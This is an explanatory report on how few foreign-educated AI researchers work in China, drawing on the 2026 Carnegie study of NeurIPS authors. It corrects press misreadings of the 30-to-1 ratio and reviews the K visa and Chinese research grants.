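# China's difficulty in recruiting foreign AI researchers: the 2026 evidence

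## What did the October 2026 reports say, and where did the finding come from?

China now employs a larger share of the world's top AI researchers than any other country, including the United States. Few of them come from abroad, and almost all earned their first degree at a Chinese university.

Both results come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published it on 23 September 2026. Ma directs Carnegie China, the endowment's research centre in Singapore. He and Yang identified where researchers with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual machine learning conference, had studied and where they work now.

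Early coverage led with China overtaking the US in AI talent. Examples include Stan (2026), *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, published on 28 September by the technology news site The Next Web, and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. In October, coverage instead reported that China could not attract foreign researchers, although it was offering them special visas and research grants.

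### From the study to the wire story

This second story reached India third-hand. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a wire story the Indian news agency issued on 12 October, credits The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. The Star had reprinted a New York Times article of 6 October by Zeyi Yang, who had drawn on the Carnegie study.

Ma and Binyi Yang wrote about where researchers come from and where they work, covering Europe, India, South Korea and Singapore as well as the United States and China. None of their six main takeaways concerns Chinese visas, grants or recruitment schemes. The newspaper coverage added the recruitment angle. The Star reprinted that reporting, and IANS then condensed it into a dozen short paragraphs.

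The IANS wire story left out the study's main result, that more top AI researchers now work in China than in the US. It mentioned America's "enduring appeal" and two dominant centres of research, so someone who read only that story would probably assume that the US still leads.

IANS also presented a ratio of people as a ratio of moves. Ma and Yang had found 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the US for each American-educated one in China, but the agency wrote that one researcher "made the reverse move" for every 30.

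IANS also reports Ma as noting that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the US had gone up, which is easy to misread. This refers to their share of the American workforce. Among top researchers working in the US, the proportion with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Over the same years, the proportion of China's own graduates who ended up abroad fell because more of them stayed at home. Both changes were possible because Chinese-educated researchers became a much larger part of the whole field.

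IANS kept the caveat that many of the researchers in the sample chose their country years ago, so recent US visa restrictions and cuts to research funding may not show in the figures yet.

Ma continued to present the results, and the framing changed again for an American audience. *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), a conversation with him recorded on 15 October for the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR), starts from the same percentages and turns to how the US can attract and keep top researchers. Its introduction does not mention China's recruitment of foreigners.

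### NeurIPS and MacroPolo's tracker

Ma and Yang took their method from the "Global AI Talent Tracker". MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, published two editions of it before closing in 2025. Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee wrote the first, which covered the 2019 NeurIPS conference. The second covered the 2022 conference.

The tracker maps AI talent by finding out where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS studied and where they work now. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and NeurIPS is among the hardest to get into. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers for its 2019 meeting, 21.6% of those submitted, and 2,671 for its 2022 meeting, or 25.6%. The same method can be used on later conferences to update the map.

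MacroPolo used the acceptance rates to label the authors roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. That inference is loose, because an acceptance rate applies to papers, and a paper's author list can include anyone from the head of a laboratory to a student on a first project. Ma and Yang instead called the authors the "Navy Seals" of the field. In this research, a "top AI researcher" is a person with an accepted NeurIPS paper, and the term does not measure individual quality. MacroPolo also separated out a much narrower group, about the top 2%, and in 2022 the US was still by far the leading place for those people to work.

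The first edition, *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020), published by Sheehan and Banerjee's think tank, MacroPolo, reported that American institutions employed nearly 60% of the top researchers in 2019. China was second, with 10.6%. Nearly a third of the top researchers came from China, already the largest source, but most of them had left.

The 2026 study continues this series at a different institution. Some of the people behind the series have also continued this work, including Sheehan, who now writes for Carnegie. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced where the 675 researchers in the 2019 sample had gone since. It followed the same individuals over time, whereas each edition of the tracker samples a new set of authors. Much of any change the tracker records between 2022 and 2025 can therefore come from newcomers to the field, without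 any researchers moving between countries.

### How the count works

Ma and Yang worked with a far larger sample than MacroPolo had. The procedure, as they and Stan describe it, ran roughly like this:

1. They started from the 5,823 papers that NeurIPS accepted for its 2025 conference. These had 25,677 authors in total, or about 4.4 for each paper.
2. They turned to OpenReview, the platform through which researchers submit papers to NeurIPS. Authors enter their own career histories there, so the raw material is self-reported.
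3. They used AI coding tools to process the profiles, and people checked the results.
4. This gave them full histories, from first degree to current employer, for more than 10,000 authors, about 40% of the total.
5. For each of these people they looked at the first degree, the graduate study and the current workplace, and added up the results by country and by institution.

The exact number of people in the sample became public later. It is 10,280, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of an article Ma wrote for the Washington Post in November. That is 40.0% of 25,677, which matches the proportion in the study. The sample is about fifteen times the size of the 2019 one, though it still leaves out some 15,000 authors.

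Students matter a good deal to a count like this because doctoral students write much of the research at any machine learning conference. MacroPolo included current graduate students in its first edition. Ma and Yang write that they kept the methodology of the earlier editions, so a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing who has never had a job is presumably counted as working in China. The new ranking of institutions would fit with that. The top three, Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST, are all universities with many doctoral students, whereas Google ranked first in 2022.

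"Working in a country" can also mean more than one thing. MacroPolo's 2020 article used an institution's headquarters to describe the workforce of US institutions, but a person's own location to describe where Chinese-educated researchers had ended up. The two measures agree for most people but differ for someone at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. He Kaiming worked there when he and his co-authors wrote their paper on deep residual networks, which 凤凰网 reports is the most cited research paper of this century by Nature's count. A tally by headquarters would have placed him in the US at the time, although he was working in China.

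### The headline shares

The share of the top researchers working in the US fell from 46% in 2022 to 34% in 2025, while the share working in China rose from 27% to 41%. The table compares these Carnegie Endowment figures with MacroPolo's for 2019.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Top researchers working in the US | nearly 60% | 46% | 34% |
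| Top researchers working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Top researchers with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |

The Information reports that China's share of the researchers rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. That leaves the rest of the world with 26.5% in 2022 and 25.2% in 2025. Because that share barely changed, almost all of China's gain corresponds to the American loss.

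The conference more than doubled in size between the 2022 and 2025 editions. If the number of authors grew at anything like the rate of the papers, the US had more top researchers in 2025 than in 2022, and its share fell because the number in China grew much faster. The fall in share does not mean that thousands of researchers moved from the US to China.

The exact Chinese share of first degrees depends on who does the counting. For 2022, MacroPolo's own figure was 47%, a point higher than Carnegie's. For 2025, The Economist's own analysis found that 51% of NeurIPS authors had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to 凤凰网. That is six points below Carnegie's figure for the same conference, but both counts show the same steep rise and put China's share above half.

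### Origin, nationality and an invented career

The October headlines were about foreigners, but the study contains no data on anyone's nationality. Ma and Yang define origin as the country where a researcher earned a first degree, so a "Chinese-origin" researcher has an undergraduate degree from China and a "US-origin" researcher has one from the US.

The country of a researcher's first degree usually matches their nationality, because most people take their first degree at home, but the rule misclassifies some well-known researchers. Fei-Fei Li, whom the Chinese press often calls the godmother of AI, grew up in Sichuan but would count as US-origin because she took her first degree at Princeton. He Kaiming, now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, so he would count as a Chinese-origin researcher working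 in the US.

The practice of inferring researchers' nationality from their degrees predates the October coverage. MacroPolo used the same educational data to describe 42% of the top researchers in 2022 as "foreign nationals" working in a different country. IANS made a similar inference when it wrote of "foreign-born scientists". Strictly, a foreign researcher in China is someone who works there and is not a Chinese citizen, and the Carnegie data provide only indirect evidence of how many such people there are.

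Chen Yu, a hypothetical researcher, takes a first degree in Wuhan, moves to Pittsburgh for a doctorate, and then joins a company in Seattle. While in Seattle, Chen counts in the study as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the US. This lowers China's retention rate, the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China, which was 69% in 2025. It also adds one to America's net gain and one to China's net loss.

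Now suppose Chen accepts a post in Hangzhou. China's retention rate goes up again, and the entries for gain and loss cancel out. Chen is now a returnee, a Chinese researcher who studied or worked abroad and came back. Chen is also a homegrown researcher, a term for anyone who took a first degree in China and works there, even if they spent years elsewhere in between.

Finally, if Chen had a Malaysian passport, the study's figures would be the same. Chen would be a foreign researcher whom China had recruited from the US, the kind of person the October headlines were about, but the data would show only one more Chinese graduate working in China. Conversely, a Chinese citizen who goes to university in Michigan and then takes a job in Shanghai would wrongly appear as an American arrival.

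A country's net gain or loss is the number of researchers who work there minus the number who took their first degree there. It is not a record of people coming and going. For 2025, the Carnegie Endowment gives the US a net gain of 2,145 and China a net loss of 1,729. China's loss is about 17% of the 10,280 people in the sample, which matches, allowing for rounding, the gap between the 57% who took their first degree in China and the 41% who work there.

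A net loss of 1,729 could mean that 1,729 Chinese-origin researchers worked abroad and nobody came to China from elsewhere, or that 2,229 worked abroad and 500 came in. Calculating the number of arrivals requires both the net figure and the retention rate.

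## How many of China's top AI researchers come from abroad?

Fewer than 3% of the top AI researchers working in China in 2025 had earned their first degree in another country, compared with 65% in the US.

The counts behind these percentages come from the Carnegie study's country tables. 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, gives the main ones. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 researchers, of whom 4,174 worked in China. Of those 4,174, 4,056 had a first degree from a university in China and only 118 had one from a university elsewhere.

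The October coverage relied on a different number from the study, a ratio of 30 to 1, and at least two outlets misread it.

### The 30-to-1 ratio

The Carnegie Endowment reports that 30 Chinese-origin researchers worked in the US in 2025 for each US-origin researcher who worked in China. In 2022, the ratio was 46 to 1.

According to 헤럴드경제, 21.2% of the 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers, or about 1,250 people, worked in the US. Dividing that number by 30 gives about 42 US-origin researchers in China.

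Both numbers cover everyone who was in the country in 2025, however long they had been there. For example, the Chinese-origin total in the US includes both someone who left Beijing for Stanford in 2003 and someone who started a doctorate in Texas in 2024. Ma and Yang did not count how many researchers moved in any year.

The Straits Times mistook the ratio for a count of moves four days before IANS did. The summary line of its *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, includes the phrase "only one in China made the opposite journey". The study's wording probably encouraged this reading, since it labels the ratio a "balance of talent flows". Its description of the earlier figure is clearer: "46 Chinese-origin in U.S. for every 1 U.S.-origin in China".

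The "1" in the ratio counts only researchers whose first degree is from the US, so it leaves out Chinese researchers who return from there, and the ratio understates how many people move from the US to China. Yang Zhilin, for example, took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Because his first degree is Chinese, a return like his slightly reduces the "30" but doesn't add to the "1".

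Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who studied or worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. If the roughly 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the US in 2025 moved to Chinese institutions at the same rate, about 125 would be working there by 2031. That is three times the number of US-origin researchers Ma and Yang found in China.

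The comparison is rough, because Sheehan and Zhuang went by an institution's headquarters and not by where its researchers live.

### From net loss to arrivals

Anyone with the study's headline percentages can get close to the figure of 118 arrivals. The steps are arithmetic on rounded figures:

1. The share of the sample working in China was 40.6%. Applied to 10,280 people, that gives about 4,174.
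2. Adding China's net loss of 1,729 gives about 5,903 researchers of Chinese origin.
3. China retained 69% of them, or about 4,073.
4. Subtracting 4,073 from 4,174 leaves about 100 people who work in China and took a first degree elsewhere.

The last step finds the difference between two large, nearly equal numbers, so rounding the retention rate changes the result substantially. A rate rounded to 69% could be anywhere from 68.5% to 69.5%, which gives between 70 and 130 arrivals. 헤럴드경제 reports the rate as 68.7%, which brings the estimate to within a person or two of the 118 in the tables. It also reports that 1,847 Chinese-origin researchers worked abroad, and subtracting the 118 arrivals gives the net loss of 1,729.

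The US, by contrast, had 3,514 top researchers, a net gain of 2,145. This means 1,369 people in the sample had taken their first degree there, of whom 1,214 had stayed and 155 worked abroad. The other 2,300 top researchers working in the US had come from elsewhere.

The percentages in the Yonhap report are precise enough to repeat the calculation for South Korea and for Europe without the UK. Both results are estimates, and the European one assumes that the study treats the region as a single bloc, counting a German who works in Paris as having stayed.

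| | Top researchers working there | First degree from there | Working there with a first degree from elsewhere | Share of those working there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,174 | 5,903 | 118 | 2.8% |
| United States | 3,514 | 1,369 | 2,300 | 65% |
| Europe without the UK | 706 | about 660 | about 310 | 44% |
| South Korea | 487 | about 590 | about 35 | 7% |

More than half of the foreign-educated researchers in the US, about 1,250 of 2,300, came from China. Excluding them, the US still has about 1,050 foreign-educated researchers, nearly nine times as many as China has in total.

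China's share of researchers with a foreign first degree is low partly because China trains so many researchers itself. In the sample, 57% took their first degree in China, so if researchers took jobs around the world at random, 43% of those working in China would have a foreign one. In South Korea, which produces under 6% of the sample, the share would be 94%. China's actual share of 2.8% is about a fifteenth of its random share, and South Korea's 7% is about a thirteenth.

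By that standard, South Korea draws barely more foreign-educated researchers than China. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a set of regional breakdowns of the 2022 data, already credited South Korea's leading institute, KAIST, with helping to build "an entirely domestic AI talent pool". Europe and the US also fall short of the share they would have if researchers took jobs at random. Europe reaches only about half of it, and the US reaches three quarters.

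### Three years earlier

The foreign-educated share of researchers working in China was about the same in 2022. 헤럴드경제 reports that 1,460 researchers in that year's sample, or 46.3%, were of Chinese origin, which implies a sample of about 3,150. The Information reports that 27.1% of the sample worked in China, which is about 854 people. About 826 of the Chinese-origin researchers had stayed in China, which leaves about 28 people who came from abroad, or 3.3% of those working there.

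The number of arrivals rose from 28 to 118 mostly because the 2025 sample was more than three times as big. Foreign-educated researchers in China went from about 0.9% to 1.1% of the whole sample, while China's total share rose by 13.5 percentage points. Arrivals from abroad account for roughly a quarter of one point of that increase, and people with Chinese first degrees account for the rest.

### The same comparison per head

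The 30-to-1 ratio reflects both how likely researchers are to work in the other country and how many researchers each country produces. The sample contains 4.3 times as many Chinese-origin researchers as US-origin ones, so the ratio would be 4.3 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country.

Dividing each group by the size of its own pool removes this effect. About 21% of Chinese-origin researchers work in the US, and about 3% of US-origin researchers (42 out of 1,369) work in China. A Chinese-origin researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the US as a US-origin researcher is to work in China, which is still a wide gap but much smaller than 30 to 1.

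In 2022, almost 32% of Chinese-origin researchers worked in the US, while 1.6% of US-origin researchers worked in China, a per-head gap of about 20 to 1. China's pool was growing much faster than America's, which pushed the raw ratio up, so it fell by only a third between the two editions.

These shares are easy to get wrong when calculated from press reports. For example, a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA cites a Paulson Institute finding that 38% of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie study reports that the share rose by four points by 2025. Adding the two figures gives 42%, which would put a quarter of all Chinese-origin researchers in the US.

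The country figures give a lower share. About 1,250 of the 3,514 researchers in the US (36%) had a Chinese first degree, up from 32% in 2022. The four-point rise is therefore right, but it begins from a lower starting point.

Ma and Yang's 2022 figures differ slightly from those MacroPolo published at the time. Their Carnegie study places 46% of that year's top researchers at American institutions, while Sheehan and Zhuang, citing the older edition, give 42%. The two editions may have treated multinational companies or students differently. Combining figures from both makes both countries' shares too high, but the per-head gap remains seven to one because it depends only on the ratio and the sizes of the two pools.

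Researchers from other countries may be a better test of how attractive the US and China are to foreigners, since neither is home to them. About 3,010 people in the sample took their first degree outside both countries, in places such as India, South Korea or Germany. Roughly 1,050 of them (35%) worked in the US and about 76 (2.5%) worked in China. This gap of 14 to 1 is twice as wide as the one between Chinese and American graduates.

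### Passports and first degrees

Sheehan and Zhuang call the country where a researcher earned their first degree a "rough proxy" for their country of origin. Counting foreigners in China this way includes some Chinese researchers and misses some foreign ones.

The 118 arrivals include Chinese citizens who went abroad for a first degree and later worked in China, so 118 is too high a count of foreigners. These returnees could be a large part of the total, because universities in the US, Britain and Australia teach many Chinese undergraduates, who have far more reason than their classmates to take a job in China. The same problem affects the count of 42 US-origin researchers in China, so the ratio of Chinese people in the US to Americans in China is probably higher than 30 to 1.

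Foreign citizens who took a first degree in China and now work there count as homegrown, so the figures understate the number of foreigners. Some came to China as students. Others grew up in China, became citizens of another country and then returned. These returnees are legally foreigners in China because it does not recognise dual nationality. The October articles were hardly about them, but a count by passport would include them.

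Even a small share of foreigners among the 4,056 homegrown researchers would change the total, because 1% of that group is about 41 people, or about a third of the 118 arrivals. If half of the arrivals were Chinese citizens and 1% of the homegrown group were foreign, China would have about 100 foreign researchers in the sample, close to the original count of 118.

The foreign share is unlikely to be much higher. For foreigners to make up 10% of the top researchers in China, all 118 arrivals and about 300 of the homegrown researchers (one in fourteen) would have to be foreign.

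There seems to be no count of this group by nationality that could show how many come from abroad. Even The Economist's analysis of the 2025 conference used MacroPolo's method, which classifies researchers by their degrees.

If the study counts Hong Kong as part of China, some of the 118 probably work at Hong Kong's universities, which teach in English and have long hired from abroad. The number on the mainland would then be even lower.

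### The authors nobody traced

Ma and Yang could not trace 60% of the authors. Their count excludes anyone whose OpenReview profile lists a doctorate and a job but no first degree. The effect on the number of arrivals depends on whether foreign-educated researchers in China leave more gaps in their profiles than Chinese-educated researchers do.

The Economist found that 51% of authors started out in China, compared with Carnegie's 57%. This is a partial check on Carnegie's figure because it comes from a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. If both figures are right, Ma and Yang traced about 45% of the authors with Chinese first degrees and only 35% of the others.

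That would make Ma and Yang's count of foreign-educated researchers too low. If the same imbalance holds among people working in China, correcting for it raises the foreign-educated share from 2.8% to about 3.6%. The true share would be 10% only if about 15% of the untraced authors in China had foreign first degrees, more than five times the rate among those Ma and Yang traced.

The calculation also depends on the retention rate, which seems sound. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing The Economist's data, reports that nearly 70% of the Chinese graduates had stayed in the country.

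### One conference

NeurIPS authors are a small part of China's AI workforce. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China, according to 凤凰网. The foreign-educated share of this wider group is probably lower than 2.8%, because the universities and laboratories that publish most at NeurIPS are also the best known abroad and have the most money for recruiting there.

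A headcount can also understate what foreign recruits contribute, because it counts a famous professor and a doctoral student with one paper equally. A university recruiting from abroad may well want the professor. The mix of researchers can change a great deal towards the top of the field. MacroPolo (2019), an early study of the 2018 conference, found that Chinese-born researchers produced only about 9% of the most elite work but a much larger share of the tier below it.

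Many researchers at Chinese companies publish little or nothing. The count of 118 omits foreign engineers who do not publish, so the true number of arrivals must be somewhat higher. It is unclear whether the foreign share would also rise, because the count omits their Chinese colleagues too.

The evidence on how much American companies rely on Chinese researchers is mixed. Among NeurIPS authors in the US, 36% have a Chinese first degree. 凤凰网 reports that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list. It also cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. If OpenAI is typical of the leading American companies, the NeurIPS figure overstates their reliance on Chinese graduates and the 30 to 1 ratio is too high for them, but if Meta's laboratory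 is typical, the ratio is too low.

### Students and small numbers

Many of the Chinese-origin researchers in the US are probably doctoral students who haven't yet decided where to settle. China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an online guide to China's AI researchers, warns that ratios from a single moment can mislead for this reason. It covers nearly 11,000 researchers with Chinese affiliations who published at NeurIPS or two similar conferences between 2020 and 2025. The group that finished a doctorate in 2025 is nine times the size of the 2015 group, and decisions to return often come seven to ten years later. A ratio that included only people who had settled would probably be below 30 to 1.

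The fall from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025 is much less certain than the imbalance itself. About 464 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2022 sample worked in the US, so the ratio implies only ten US-origin researchers in China. Five more would have lowered it to 31 to 1, close to the 2025 figure. MacroPolo gave a similar warning about its country breakdowns of the 2022 data, some of which covered very few people.

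If both samples are treated as random draws, the standard margin of error for the 2022 ratio runs from about 25 to 1 to nearly 100 to 1. For 2025 it runs from roughly 22 to 1 to 41 to 1. These ranges overlap, so chance alone could explain the whole change. The fall in the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the US, from 32% to 21%, is more reliable because it is based on hundreds of people in each sample.

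## What does China offer foreign researchers, and what have earlier offers achieved?

China's most generous recruitment packages have gone mainly to Chinese scientists working abroad. The main new offer for foreigners is the K visa. Seven months after the visa took effect, the government had not published its age limits for applicants or said how many people held one.

The Straits Times cited the visa and "lucrative research grants" as signs that China had opened its doors over the past two years. The visa came too late to affect the Carnegie count of 118 foreign-educated researchers, because authors submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May 2025 and the visa took effect that October.

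### What the K visa allows

The K visa is the thirteenth category of ordinary visa in China. Premier Li Qiang signed the decree creating it, State Council Order 814, on 7 August 2025, and it took effect on 1 October. India's World, an Indian foreign affairs magazine, traces the policy to a Communist Party resolution of July 2024, in which the party promised to explore an immigration system for highly skilled people. Li signed the decree before the US decided in September 2025 to charge employers $100,000 for new H-1B work visas, although many newspapers presented the K visa as a response to that decision.

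The order is short, with two clauses on the visa in the English text that Beijing Foreign Studies University posted for its students (*The Regulations of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). One clause creates the visa for "foreign young scientific and technological talents". The other requires applicants to meet criteria set by the "relevant competent Chinese authorities" and to submit documents. Neither mentions an age, a degree or a length of stay.

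Officials supplied some of the missing detail in August 2025. As China Daily's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025) reports, an applicant needs one of two things:

- a bachelor's degree or higher in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) from a recognised university or research institution
- a post teaching or researching one of those subjects at such an institution.

"Recognised" may be too generous a translation of the Chinese word 知名, which appears in 沈 (2026), *制度型开放助推外国青年科技人才引进的价值与路径*, an article on recruiting young foreign scientists. Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists* (2025) uses "renowned", which is closer. A graduate of an ordinary state university in India or Brazil would probably meet a "recognised" requirement but might not meet a "renowned" one. The institution can be in China or abroad, so foreigners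 who have just graduated from a Chinese university can also qualify.

The officials also left "young" undefined, saying only that there is an age requirement. India's World gives a range of 18 to 45, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* treats that range as an outside interpretation.

The K visa's main new feature is that applicants need no employer or host in China. Readers can compare it with the older routes for researchers using a document list from the Chinese Consulate General in Denpasar, Indonesia.

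| Visa | Purpose | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Work | A work permit, or the official notice for one |
| R | High-level specialists, or people with urgently needed skills | A confirmation letter for high-level foreign talent |
| F | Exchanges, visits and study tours | An invitation from an organisation or person in China |
| K | Young foreign scientists and technologists | Proof of age, education or work experience, with no invitation |

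The information in the K visa row comes from the official announcements. The consulate's list does not include the visa, but the list seems to date from before the visa existed.

The government has promised K visa holders more entries, longer validity and longer stays than other visas give, without publishing figures for any of them. *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025), an official summary, also states that holders may take part in exchanges in education, culture, science and technology, and pursue related entrepreneurial and business activities.

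That list does not include ordinary employment. In *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?*, written for a site that advertises jobs in China to foreigners, Wilde (2025) concludes that the visa does not authorise its holder to take a job, so anyone who wanted to stay and work would have to convert it to a standard work visa. She compares it to the permits that let graduates remain in Britain or Japan while they look for work.

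Others have read the visa more broadly. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says a holder can work in China without a sponsor, and China Daily quotes the accounting firm KPMG as calling the visa a new pathway into the country "for work purposes". Wilde's reading fits the official list better. KPMG's phrase is also compatible with Wilde's reading, since a person can enter to look for work and apply for a permit afterwards.

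With a K visa, a machine learning graduate from Hanoi could visit laboratories in Shenzhen, give talks and set up a company. To take a salaried job at one of those laboratories, she would still need an employer to support a work permit, and she might also need work experience. 虎嗅网's *越来越多的亚非青年留学中国，却困在“35岁红线”里* (2026), an article on Asian and African students in China, reports that foreigners moving from a student visa to a work visa usually need two years' experience, though there are exemptions. If the same rule applies to K visa holders, many of the new graduates the visa is meant to attract could not switch to a work visa straight away.

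She would also have to find the job. Loo (2026), in *China got cool for foreigners. But can they find a job there?*, quotes the head of the recruitment platform HiredChina as saying that the number of foreigners seeking posts in China has nearly doubled since 2023. Chinese employers' demand for foreign staff has grown fastest at their overseas branches, while the share of foreigners coming to China itself has risen only gradually. These figures cover all occupations, so AI researchers may be doing better, but the K visa does not by itself create openings.

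### The rollout

Yicai Global's *China Unveils New Visa Category for Young STEM Talents* reported that when the State Council announced the visa, it left the detailed conditions to embassies and consulates, which were to publish them on their websites. On 2 October 2025, the day after the visa took effect, Caixin's *China to Launch New Visa to Lure Young Tech Talent* (2025) still described the launch as in progress, and the procedures had not appeared.

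Some media attributed the delay to the national holidays, which ended on 8 October. On 10 October, India's World found that Chinese embassies still did not list the visa. Wilde reported that, as of 24 December, it was also missing from the official list of China's visa application centres, and no embassy had published detailed procedures. A commentary in The Diplomat called the scheme "largely theoretical" and contrasted the delay with China's recent visa waivers for tourists and business visitors, which the government often announced only a week before they began.

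There is less evidence from 2026. Around May, *Thị thực tài năng toàn cầu mới của Trung Quốc*, a guide to China's new global talent visa on an Armenian law firm's website, stated that the government had not published age thresholds, application fees, rules for family members or the number of visas issued. The firm sells immigration advice, which makes it a weak source, but nothing from the Chinese government contradicts the guide. In August, International Services Shanghai's *Decision of the State Council on Amending the Regulations* (2026), an entry on the city government's English site, listed the order as in force nationwide but did not explain how to apply.

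In *人才“马拉松”，拼的是制度韧性*, a September article in a magazine for Chinese students and scholars overseas, 苏 (2026) nevertheless describes the visa as a pass for free travel in and out of China, available to anyone willing to develop a career there. He gives no figures for applications or approvals. A month later, 虎嗅网, drawing on a report in Nature, wrote more cautiously that the visa would need time to have an effect.

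The K visa is law, but it is unclear whether a researcher can get one at a Chinese consulate in December 2026. Some consulates may be issuing it without announcing it. Without an official count, nobody outside the government can tell whether demand is low or the visa is hard to get.

China's previous visa for skilled foreigners, the R visa, had an even slower start. The government introduced it for high-level specialists in 2013, and Wilde writes that workable procedures followed only in 2017. At the same pace, the K visa would become usable in 2029. One precedent does not establish that the K visa will take as long, but Wilde gives reasons to expect a similar delay. The K visa involves rules on employment, residence permits and social insurance, so several agencies have to agree on how it works. Public hostility to the visa may also have made officials cautious.

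The R visa had problems even after it opened to applicants. Global Neighbours' *China to Launch New Visa to Lure Young Tech Talent*, which appears to be a copy of the Caixin report, cites scholars who criticised its long manual reviews and inflexibility. Regions also applied different standards for "high-level talent". The K visa could easily have the same problem, because "young" and "renowned" are at least as open to interpretation, and each consulate would have to decide what they mean.

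Applicants now also face stricter checks. Under new entry and exit rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, China can bar a foreigner for one to five years for making false statements in a visa application, according to CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* (2026). Loo reports that officials are also examining supporting documents more closely. These checks apply to every visa, but K visa applicants have no employer to vouch for them, so their applications depend more on their own documents.

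### Grants for foreigners and grants for returnees

Several Chinese grants are open to foreigners, and some are only for foreigners. Unlike the K visa, most require a host institution, so researchers have to find one in China before applying. The grants vary widely in size.

The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, runs one scheme for each group. Its Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas) supports researchers who have built careers abroad. Recent calls have offered 1 million to 3 million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $420,000) over three years. Applicants normally need three years of work at a foreign institution after their doctorate, and winners must give up any foreign job and work full time in China. Times Higher Education puts the age limit at 40. Foreign citizens can apply, but the conditions describe a Chinese scientist working overseas. The foundation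 does not appear to publish how many winners hold a foreign passport.

In calls from the early 2020s, the foundation's Research Fund for International Scientists paid 200,000 yuan a year to junior scientists, 400,000 to mid-level scientists and 800,000 to senior scientists, for one or two years at a time. Only foreign citizens are eligible, so the number of awards would be a better measure of foreign recruitment than almost any other Chinese statistic, but many recipients may already have been working in China when they applied.

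The Talented Young Scientist Programme has an age limit of 45 and brings researchers from developing countries to Chinese institutions for six months or a year. These visits can lead to joint papers, and sometimes to a permanent post, but they are too short to count as recruitment in the usual sense.

Another scheme for short stays shows how small some of these programmes are. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于开展2026年度国际青年人才来华交流项目申报工作的提示* sets out the rules for the 2026 round of an exchange programme for young foreigners:

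- Only institutions can apply. A foreign researcher cannot.
- The foreign participant must study at, have graduated from or work for an institution outside China.
- Each host can propose at most two visits, two internships and two short-term jobs.
- All projects have to take place between 1 April and 31 December 2026.

A university with dozens of AI laboratories could therefore bring in at most six people for up to nine months, and the funding body would then choose among the proposals.

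Foreign researchers can also build longer careers in China. China Daily describes Dambaru Ballab Kattel, a climate scientist from Nepal who took his doctorate at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. After working in Germany and Pakistan, he returned to his old institute in 2016 with support from the academy's President's International Fellowship Initiative, and he is now an associate professor there. The fellowship clearly helped, but he and the institute's staff already knew each other, so his case is weaker evidence that a grant can attract someone with no previous ties to China.

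China's largest offer to foreigners, by headcount, is a place at a university. 虎嗅网 reports that about 380,000 international students attended Chinese universities in the 2024–25 academic year, 15% more than a year earlier. About 72,000 of them were taking master's degrees or doctorates. About 8% of the international students, or some 30,000 people, receive Chinese government scholarships, which cover tuition and pay a stipend. Nine in ten pay their own way.

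The Carnegie figures seem to include doctoral students. If so, a Pakistani who took a first degree in Lahore and publishes at NeurIPS while studying for a doctorate in Beijing would count as one of the 118 arrivals. Some of China's small foreign-educated group may therefore have come as students and never responded to a recruitment offer.

### Bonuses, housing and city schemes

Returnees have received money for themselves as well as for their research. Chinese recruitment policies traditionally focused on Chinese-born scientists overseas and offered housing subsidies and bonuses of up to 5 million yuan ($702,000), according to *China Champions ‘K-Visa’ to Court Global STEM Talent*, a report by the Bangladeshi news outlet DigiBangla Tech.

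A chip designer who returned to China from a company in California to join one in Shanghai could receive the full 5 million yuan. If he stayed five years, the bonus would be worth 1 million yuan a year, about $140,000, on top of his salary. A foreign scientist who came for two years on the middle level of the foundation's international fund would receive 800,000 yuan in total, all of it for research. Her university might add a salary, a flat and a bonus, but she would have to negotiate them. This comparison exaggerates the usual gap because it sets the top of one scale against the middle of another.

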